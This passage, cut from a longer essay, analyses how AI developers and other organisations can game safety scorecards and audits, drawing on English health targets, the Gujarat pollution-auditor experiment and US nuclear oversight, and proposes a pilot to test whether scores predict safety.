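| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 60 |
| 90 | 10 | 90 | 28 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 20 |

Each day the developer moves from testing to paperwork raises the score by 1 and lowers safety by 0.8. If it goes from an even split to 90 days of paperwork, its score rises from 50 to 90 while its safety falls by more than half. The paperwork is genuine and slightly useful, so an auditor would find nothing wrong with it.

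The same numbers can show how a score stops being valid. Suppose three developers have 50, 100 and 150 staff-days and each divides them evenly. Their scores are 25, 50 and 75, and their safety levels are 30, 60 and 90, so the score predicts safety perfectly. A government learns of this and announces it will buy only from the top scorer. The middle developer then switches to the 90/10 split.

| Developer | Score before | Safety before | Score after | Safety after |
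|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 25 | 30 | 25 | 30 |
| Middle | 50 | 60 | 90 | 28 |
| Large | 75 | 90 | 75 | 90 |

The government now buys from the least safe of the three.

Raising the score does not conflict with improving safety if a day of paperwork does at least as much for safety as a day of testing. This is plausible at a company that has almost nothing in writing. If each of the first ten days of paperwork added 2 to safety, because staff learnt who could stop a release, those days would raise both the score and safety, and the conflict would begin on the eleventh day. This may be one reason why low ratings were more informative than high ones in the accident studies.

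The conflict also disappears if a day of testing earns at least as much credit as a day of paperwork. Half credit for testing is not enough, because the developer would still gain half a point for each day it moved from testing to paperwork. The assessor also has to judge how good the testing is, or the developer can fill the days with easy tests.

Finally, the harm in the original example comes from the fixed budget, which forces the developer to take days from testing to do more paperwork. The developer may be able to hire people instead. If it started with an even split and hired people for 40 more days of paperwork, its score would rise to 90 and its safety would rise from 60 to 68.

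From 2001 the Department of Health published star ratings for English health service organisations, based on about 50 kinds of target, and managers whose organisations did badly risked losing their jobs. According to Bevan and Hood, one major hospital met its waiting-time target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. A parliamentary committee reported that 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result, and Bevan and Hood think that figure is probably too low.

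### Methods and the evidence for them

The simplest method is to prepare for the measurement period. English emergency departments had a target of dealing with patients within four hours. Surveys by the British Medical Association found that many hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while their performance was being measured. In 2004/05, official figures showed that 96% of patients were dealt with within four hours, but only 77% of patients in a survey said they had been. Some patients may have misremembered, but that probably doesn't explain the whole 19-point gap.

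Companies can also prepare their staff for an evaluation. *Can you trust software capability evaluations?* (O'Connell, 2000) describes how contractors distorted the evaluations that the US government used to judge their maturity. They coached employees and gave evaluators deliberately vague answers or too much detail. An AI company could do the same by rehearsing its reviewers' answers or giving an auditor 5,000 documents the day before the interviews.

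A second method is to narrow what the assessor looks at. O'Connell found that contractors offered unsuitable projects as samples of their work. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder found that some American law schools moved applicants with low test scores into part-time programmes, which a prominent ranking did not count.

In England, ambulance services had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. The share of emergency calls classed as life-threatening ranged from under 10% to over 50% across services. This range does not prove manipulation, because the definition was unclear, but the unclear definition gave services ample opportunity to manipulate their classifications. AI companies have a similar opportunity when they interpret the terms "frontier model" and "release".

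The third method is to choose a lenient auditor. Route Fifty's *Maintain control* (2002) warned that a software company could claim a maturity level much more easily than a customer could verify it, because certified auditors, not the Software Engineering Institute, awarded the levels. Companies therefore had an opportunity to choose auditors this way, but the article does not show how many did. Blewett and O'Keeffe, in *Weighing the pig never made it heavier*, name auditors' lack of independence and skill as one of five ways workplace safety audits fail.

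A company can raise its published score by choosing among auditors, even if none of them is lenient. Suppose three equally good teams each score it separately, with a standard error of 4.5 points, and the company publishes only the highest result. On average, that result will be almost 4 points above the company's true score. With five teams, the difference is about 5 points.

Goodhart notes that the authorities who set targets often want to show that organisations have met them, so they may not act when they notice manipulation. Bevan and Hood found that nobody systematically audited the English health figures, although the organisations being rated supplied much of the data. They compare this with the Soviet Union, where supervisors depended on the same production figures as the factories and sometimes encouraged the gaming.

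Under-reporting has the strongest evidence. A study by the English health inspectorate found signs that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" response times to under eight minutes. In unaltered records, the number of calls declines unevenly as response times get longer, but the altered records had a spike at eight minutes and too few calls just after it. The National Audit Office, which audits central government, found that nine health service trusts had improperly changed their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. Some changes looked deliberate, while others came from junior staff following an incorrect procedure. Under-reporting may also explain why reported injuries in South African mines fell while the death rate stayed the same.

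It is harder to prove that an organisation wrote a policy to match the criteria, because such a policy looks the same as a good one. Blewett and O'Keeffe's other categories include paperwork produced only for the audit, and "goal displacement", in which organisations pursue the audit score and lose sight of safety. They conclude from their work on South Australian organisations that safety auditing has become a ritual. Their list of failures does not show how often each one happens.

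The last method is to influence the criteria or the target. Soviet planners based each year's target on the previous year's output, so a sensible factory director would beat the plan by 5% but never by 25%. Bevan and Hood also cite a claim that some of the British government's spending targets after 1998 were undemanding because of gaming. A company that comments on draft criteria may be trying to weaken them, but it may also know that one is unworkable.

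In the studies that Bevan and Hood cite, between 7% and 33% of organisations gamed their targets. They warn that this evidence came to light haphazardly and can't support an accurate estimate. They also worry that gaming spreads, because honest managers see that they get lower star ratings for being honest. When an organisation reports meeting a target, an outsider needs further evidence to tell whether all is well, whether unmeasured work has suffered, whether the organisation met the target in a way that defeats the target's purpose, or whether the data are false.

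### Evidence and suspicion about AI companies

No published evidence appears to show an AI company deliberately gaming a governance scorecard. The best-documented reason to suspect that it happens involves the assessor as well as the company.

G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, launched its frontier safety framework in February 2025 (Cabral, 2025, *Abu Dhabi’s G42 launches AI safety framework amid global concern over regulation*). G42 says it built the framework with SaferAI and METR, and in a press release it credits them with helping to shape its governance and risk mitigation strategies. SaferAI later gave the framework a score of 24%, ranking it third of 12. Stelling and colleagues disclose SaferAI's role in footnotes.

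The scores only partly support the suspicion. G42 scored within 3 points of the median for identifying, analysing and treating risks. It scored 38% for governance, 18 points above the median and second only to Anthropic. SaferAI gave it 90% on four governance criteria: a management risk committee, external audits, protection for staff who speak up, and sharing information with governments and other companies. With a median governance score, G42's overall score would have been about 20%, just behind Meta and Google DeepMind. But G42 scored little above the median for treating risks, although the press release says SaferAI and METR helped with risk mitigation too.

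An adviser that knows the marking scheme can help a company write what earns marks. An adviser that also does the scoring may instead recommend practices it believes in and score them correctly once the company adopts them. G42's results fit either explanation, but outsiders can check SaferAI's published reasons to see whether it treated G42's wording more generously than other companies'.

The Future of Life Institute found a clearer gap between policy and practice at Meta. It considered the quality scores for Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable, but judged that Meta undermined the policy by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. An assessor who read only the policy would have scored Meta too highly. The gap still doesn't show that Meta wrote the policy to raise its score.

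Some evidence suggests that companies are not gaming the scores. Google DeepMind and xAI both revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were working on their study, and both lost marks on several criteria. xAI dropped its commitment to have outside experts test its safeguards. Google DeepMind's framework had named three internal councils that oversaw its decisions, and the new version refers instead to an "appropriate governance function". Companies writing to get a high score from SaferAI would have kept the stronger wording.

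Companies may write their safety frameworks with regulators in mind as well as scorers. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that detailed commitments can expose a company to legal liability, and California can now fine developers for breaking their own frameworks. This gives companies a reason to avoid the firm commitments that scorecards reward. A company that worries more about the fine will write a vaguer framework and accept a lower score.

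### When responding to criteria is real improvement

A company that changes its behaviour to earn a better score may be doing what the assessor hoped. The AI Safety Index lists ways each company could raise its future scores "with relatively modest effort". Some would mainly require writing, such as publishing a whistleblower policy, but others would change who has power or what the company does. For example, the Future of Life Institute tells OpenAI to stop its leaders from overriding the internal safety advisory group, and to assess the risks of using a model internally before most staff have access to it. It also tells xAI to build a substantial safety team, which would take more than modest effort.

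If OpenAI took away its leaders' power to override the advisory group only to get a better grade, the group could still stop a dangerous release. The motive would matter later, if OpenAI stopped caring about the grade and its leaders wanted the power back.

Copying is also an ordinary way for standards to spread. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR introduced the idea of a frontier safety policy in 2023, a developer piloted the first one that September, and 12 companies later had one. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) provides model text with blanks to fill in. The text is based mainly on the EU's Code of Practice, and METR put it in the public domain, so any developer can use it.

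A company could fill in a template in an afternoon and change nothing else. But a small developer with no risk specialists might learn from the template that it needs someone to decide when a model is too dangerous to release. Two companies with identical text could therefore differ greatly in safety.

The English health targets are the best evidence here that pressure can improve results despite gaming. In 2002, 23% of emergency patients waited more than four hours. By the spring of 2004 only 5.3% did, although more people were using the service. The National Audit Office found evidence that the shorter waits had made patients more satisfied. In March 2003 almost nobody in England had been waiting more than a year for a planned hospital admission, according to official figures. In Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which had no star ratings, 10%, 16% and 22% of patients on the waiting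 list had been waiting that long.

LSE, the university where Bevan worked, quotes the writer Nicholas Timmins as having "no doubt" that the targets worked. Bevan and Hood were more cautious, because they could not tell how much of the improvement was genuine or how much unmeasured care had suffered as a result. Inspectors making spot checks at 41 hospital trusts found reporting errors at 19 but evidence of deliberate misreporting at only three. Misreporting is unlikely to explain the whole difference between England and its neighbours unless it was far more common than those checks suggest.

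The improvement was in waiting times, which the targets measured. Bevan and Hood cite a study that found no relationship between a hospital's stars and the quality of its adult intensive care. Patients could reasonably have used the stars to estimate waiting times, but not their chance of surviving a serious illness.

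## Ways to keep a score honest

The best evidence on how to make auditors more honest comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. For the study *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), the state's pollution regulator agreed to change who chose the auditors, who paid them and who checked their work.

Since 1996, highly polluting plants had needed a yearly audit from a private firm, which they chose and paid themselves. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could bar auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while proper sampling at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

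The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers put about half of them, chosen at random, under new rules for two years:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool instead of a fee from the plant.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. These visits were called back-checks.
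- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |
| Reported soot and dust readings just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check soot and dust readings just under the limit | 19% | 14% |

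The new rules greatly reduced false reporting but did not end it, since auditors still reported too many readings just under the limit. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more honestly under the new ones, so the improvement did not come simply from hiring better auditors.

The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28% according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. The regulator mostly reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for plants far above the limit, so the others had less to fear from an honest report.

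Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes together, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but no control group had the other three changes without the bonus. Duflo and colleagues also warn that auditors and back-checkers might collude over a longer period. They tentatively estimated the cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300. In 2015 Gujarat adopted random assignment and accuracy checks across the state. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* describes both as part of the tested package.

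### What carries over to AI companies

AI companies also choose and often pay their evaluators, which creates a similar conflict of interest. Developers could pay into a common fund, and an independent body could assign the auditors. But Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, while only a handful of organisations can audit a frontier developer. An AI auditor also needs months to learn how a company works, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year in such cases.

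Back-checks are harder to apply to maturity scores. A second team can measure the same chimney in the same way, but two experts may honestly disagree about whether a company's risk management is mature. If their pay depended on agreeing, they might both give the safe, predictable rating. A bonus for agreement would work better for narrow facts, such as whether a review took place before each release.

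An AI audit offers few facts to check, so random rechecks can easily miss a false report. If an auditor examines 25 releases and misreports two, a second team that rechecks five at random has about a 37% chance of picking at least one of the two. By comparison, an auditor in Gujarat who invented ten readings would have had about an 89% chance of having at least one back-checked, if the checks were independent. With so few releases, it makes sense to recheck them all.

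The plants reduced their pollution because an honest report could get their electricity cut off, but an honest audit of an AI company may change little if nobody can act on a bad result.

### Visits, drills and interviews

Other designs are meant to make it harder for a company to prepare for the audit or hide the findings. The evidence for each is weaker than the evidence for the Gujarat package.

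| Design | How it helps | Evidence | Main cost | Likely countermove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unannounced visits | Staff can't prepare for the day | English hospitals added staff when they knew the measurement period | Disruption; auditors need standing access | Delay the auditors while staff prepare |
| Criteria kept secret until the audit | Staff can't write documents to match | Mostly reasoning | Companies can't learn what good practice is | Hire former auditors |
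| Release-stopping drills | They test whether a safeguard operates | Long use in nuclear security | Staff time; risk to a real release | Rehearse, or insist on running the drill |
| Confidential staff interviews | Staff know which policies people ignore | Workers' answers tracked injuries better than managers' in Ontario mines | Time; anonymity is hard in small teams | Choose or coach the interviewees |
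| Protected incident reporting | Honest reporters avoid punishment | Indirect: fines may discourage voluntary reports | Some careless acts go unpunished | Report everything to gain protection |
| Full profile with uncertainty | A strong area can't hide a weak one | Anthropic's index score stayed level while its domain grades moved | Harder to read | Advertise only the best area |

An assessor could publish all the criteria but keep secret which ones the auditors will examine closely. If a company had faked its evidence on ten of 65 criteria and the auditors picked ten at random, there would be about a 16% chance that they examined none of the fakes. Keeping the criteria themselves secret seems a bad idea, because a small developer may learn from published criteria what it is missing.

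In a release-stopping drill, the auditor might put a failed safety test into the file for a coming release and tell only one or two senior people. The auditor then records whether anyone stops the launch, and how quickly. One drill proves little, because reviewers who catch 70% of such problems would usually pass it. They would pass five in a row only about 17% of the time.

It also matters who runs the drill. After the September 11, 2001 attacks, Congress required mock terrorist attacks at American nuclear plants, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has led them every three years at each operating reactor. In April 2026 the commissioners voted to have the plants run the drills themselves by 2028, with the NRC observing, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism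 Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026), the physicist Edwin Lyman compared the new drills to professional wrestling. An AI company that wrote its own drill could likewise choose a problem its reviewers were sure to notice.

The easiest of these changes is to publish a full profile, with a rating and margin of error for each area. A reader who saw a low rating for the authority to halt a release would then know to ask the company about it.

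### How the US nuclear regulator replaced its grades

The NRC has moved from broad grades to something closer to a profile. Before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, it gave reactors letter grades, and Three Mile Island had received Bs (Lochbaum, 2016, *Reactor Oversight Process*). The NRC then introduced the Systematic Assessment of Licensee Performance (SALP). Senior officials rated each plant 1, 2 or 3 in several broad areas, usually every 18 to 24 months, and even the lowest rating, 3, meant "acceptable".

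Taylor (1996), in *Systematic Assessment of Licensee Performance*, summarised 22 responses to a consultation, all from plant operators or their trade association. Many complained that the ratings were subjective, and that investors and the press read 1, 2 and 3 as good, fair and fail, although a plant rated 3 complied with the regulations. One operator said that the NRC held inspections at the end of a rating period just to fill the report. The respondents were interested parties, but in 1999 the NRC's own staff also called the old process frequently subjective (NRC (1999)).

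Critics outside the industry thought SALP was too slow. Lochbaum (2014), in *Nuclear Power Safety Report Cards*, argued that it drew on so much evidence from so long a period that officials could pick examples to fit what they already believed about a plant. An owner could also dismiss criticism of events from two years earlier.

In April 2000 the NRC replaced SALP with the Reactor Oversight Process, after a trial at a few reactors. Under the new process, plants report indicators such as the number of unplanned shutdowns every quarter. Inspectors also look for problems themselves. Each indicator and finding gets a colour, from green for very low risk through white and yellow to red.

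The NRC places each plant in one of five columns based on the number and seriousness of its colour ratings, rather than averaging them. Each column has a required response. One or two white results normally lead to an extra inspection, while a plant in the last column must shut down. Operators therefore know in advance what will follow a bad result, and it is harder for the regulator to ignore one.

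*Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2006), a review by the US Government Accountability Office, examined the first five full years of the process. Inspectors made more than 4,000 findings, 97% of them green. Only 156 of more than 30,000 indicator reports were outside the acceptable range. Inspections and indicators together still led to extra oversight at 79 of the 103 plants, so the process distinguished between plants better than the indicators alone did.

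The NRC's Reactor Oversight Process was weakest at spotting early decline. The Davis-Besse nuclear plant had all-green results in early 2002, when workers found a hole in its reactor lid. The NRC later gave more attention to safety culture, which some in the industry feared would bring back the subjectivity of SALP, its earlier rating system.

Lochbaum considers the new process far better than SALP, though imperfect. Under SALP, nearly two reactors a year began shutdowns of more than a year while their owners fixed safety problems. Only two did in the first 16 years of the new process. Lochbaum acknowledges that the drop could mean plants fixed problems sooner or the regulator became less demanding.

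In March 2026 the NRC approved changes that, with related cuts, reduce routine inspection hours by 38%. NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* cites 25 years of safe operation and says that some inspections took many hours but found very little. Critics doubt that plants can replace the inspectors. In *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has* (Nilsen, 2026), an NRC employee says that inspectors "have found stuff the plants did not find".

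The NRC also expects to document fewer findings of very low significance, known as green findings, because it is changing how it assesses them. Green findings made up 97% of the total in GAO's review, so the count could fall sharply even if the plants don't change. Anyone comparing plants before and after 2026 will need to account for the change in rules.

### Confidential ratings and public grades

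American nuclear plants also get ratings that the public doesn't see. After Three Mile Island, the operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends industry experts to evaluate each plant. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) reports that chief executives must attend meetings to discuss the results. A chief executive whose plant does badly faces people who understand the problem and whose opinion matters.

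Plants may be more willing to admit problems if the findings stay confidential. Critical Mass, an anti-nuclear campaign, obtained confidential INPO documents from 1992 and 1993 and compared them with the NRC's public reports on the same plants. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Study Faults NRC on Problems at Nuclear Plants*, the public reports mentioned fewer than half of the shortcomings that INPO had identified, although NRC inspectors could see INPO's findings. This is consistent with plants telling private reviewers more, but the NRC may have left out some problems because they were minor, and Critical Mass had an interest in finding fault.

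Confidentiality can keep safety information from the public. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reports on condition that it keep them secret, and the NRC refused to release them when Critical Mass asked (CaseBriefsCo's *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC*). A GAO review found about 12 cases in two years where the NRC did not publish a safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry.

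Public ratings can prompt others with power over a factory to act. In 2017, the regulator in the Indian state of Maharashtra began publishing star ratings of factories based on government tests of their emissions. J-PAL reports that, in early results, publicly rated factories were more likely to receive a legally actionable notice from the regulator.

Brundage and colleagues propose giving an AI company's full audit report to its board and senior executives, and sometimes to regulators, and publishing a shorter version. This could preserve some candour, but the short version has to include the worst findings. Private pressure from peers is likely to be weaker than in nuclear power, because an accident at one reactor can threaten every operator's business, while an AI company may gain customers when a competitor has an accident.

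### Who should check the AI auditors

Brundage and colleagues want a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation from bad auditors. The government would approve its standards. They model it on the board that a 2002 law created to oversee the auditors of American public companies. They also propose that auditors disclose their financial ties, use standard contracts and wait before taking jobs at companies they have audited.

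The 2002 law still let companies choose and pay their own auditors. Three former heads of the US securities regulator had supported making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not require it. Supervision can catch an auditor who breaks the rules, but it does not remove the auditor's incentive to please the client. Brundage and colleagues therefore also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors.

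A separate audit standards board could decide what counts as a release, what evidence each rating needs and when the criteria change. Auditors would then have less room to compete by offering easier definitions. But AI companies might dominate the board, because they have the most expertise and the most at stake. The NRC invited states and public interest groups to comment on SALP, and none did, so an AI standards board might have to pay independent experts to take part.

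Public bodies could do the most sensitive audits, such as those involving weapons knowledge or the security of model weights. Government staff can handle classified information and don't rely on the company for future work, but they do depend on politicians. Allison Macfarlane, a former head of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, told CNN that political influence on a regulator can put a whole country at risk, citing collusion between the government and the plant operator before the Fukushima disaster. A government that sees its AI companies as national champions may not want its auditors to find serious problems.

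Paying auditors mainly for the unsafe behaviour they catch may also, according to game theory, make effective audits unprofitable. Suppose an audit costs $500,000 and the auditor earns $2 million for finding a serious violation but nothing otherwise. The auditor breaks even if one audit in four finds a violation. If thorough audits persuade companies to behave, and only one in 20 still has a violation, the auditor earns an average of $100,000 per audit, which is $400,000 less than it costs. The best auditors then go out of business, and companies can return to unsafe behaviour.

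A flat fee with a penalty for missing a violation avoids this, but the penalty has to be large. Suppose an auditor can save $400,000 by doing almost no work, 30% of companies have a violation, and a second team rechecks 20% of audits. A lazy auditor then has only a 6% chance of paying the penalty, so it must exceed about $6.7 million to make laziness unprofitable. Gujarat's bonus was easier to apply because a back-check could expose an invented reading at a clean plant as well as a dirty one. An AI auditor's supervisors could similarly check whether the auditor examined the records and carried out the interviews.

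### A pilot that could test a score

These designs could make a score more honest without making it a good measure of safety. A government or foundation could test that with a two-stage pilot.

The first stage would measure reliability at 20 organisations. Before recruiting them, the sponsor would publish and freeze the criteria, weights, gates and evidence rules. An independent body would then randomly assign two audit teams to each organisation and pay them from a common fund. The teams would visit in the same month, draw their own samples and not discuss their ratings. Brundage and colleagues estimated that a basic audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, so the 40 audits would cost $12 million to $24 million.

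A sample of twenty organisations is large enough to rule out a hopeless method but too small to confirm a good one. If the measured reliability were 0.7, the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.9. If the measured reliability were below 0.5, the sponsor should revise the criteria instead of going on to the second stage.

The second stage would test whether scores predict harm. If the true correlation between score and harm is −0.5, the score's reliability is 0.8 and the outcome measure's is 0.5, the expected measured correlation is only about −0.32. The pilot would need about 76 organisations to have an 80% chance of detecting it, so it would have to include smaller developers and companies that build products on other firms' models. Two basic audits of each organisation would cost about $46 million to $91 million in total.

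Before the first audit, the sponsor would register the outcomes it will measure over the following year. They should not depend on what a company chooses to disclose. Suitable ones include:

- the share of a hidden set of harmful requests that the company's products help with
- the share of planted faults that its staff catch in release drills
- the time its staff take to notice a simulated break-in

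The people measuring these outcomes must not know the scores. The sponsor would also register one main analysis that adjusts for company size and model capability, because a score is of little use if it predicts no better than those two facts.

The sponsor would immediately publish the scores of a randomly chosen half of the organisations and keep the rest sealed for a year, unless an auditor finds an urgent danger. If the scores predict outcomes in the sealed half but not in the published half, publication may have led organisations to game the score or to fix the problems it revealed. With 38 organisations in each half, the comparison could detect only a large difference.

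If a criterion proves badly worded, the sponsor may change it only between rounds, and must then publish bridged scores beside the original scores. The test of prediction uses only the original scores.

The sponsor should also commit to publishing the result whatever it is. With 76 organisations, a measured correlation of zero would rule out a true correlation stronger than about 0.23 in either direction. That would be good evidence that the score, at least as those auditors produced it, should not guide decisions about safety.
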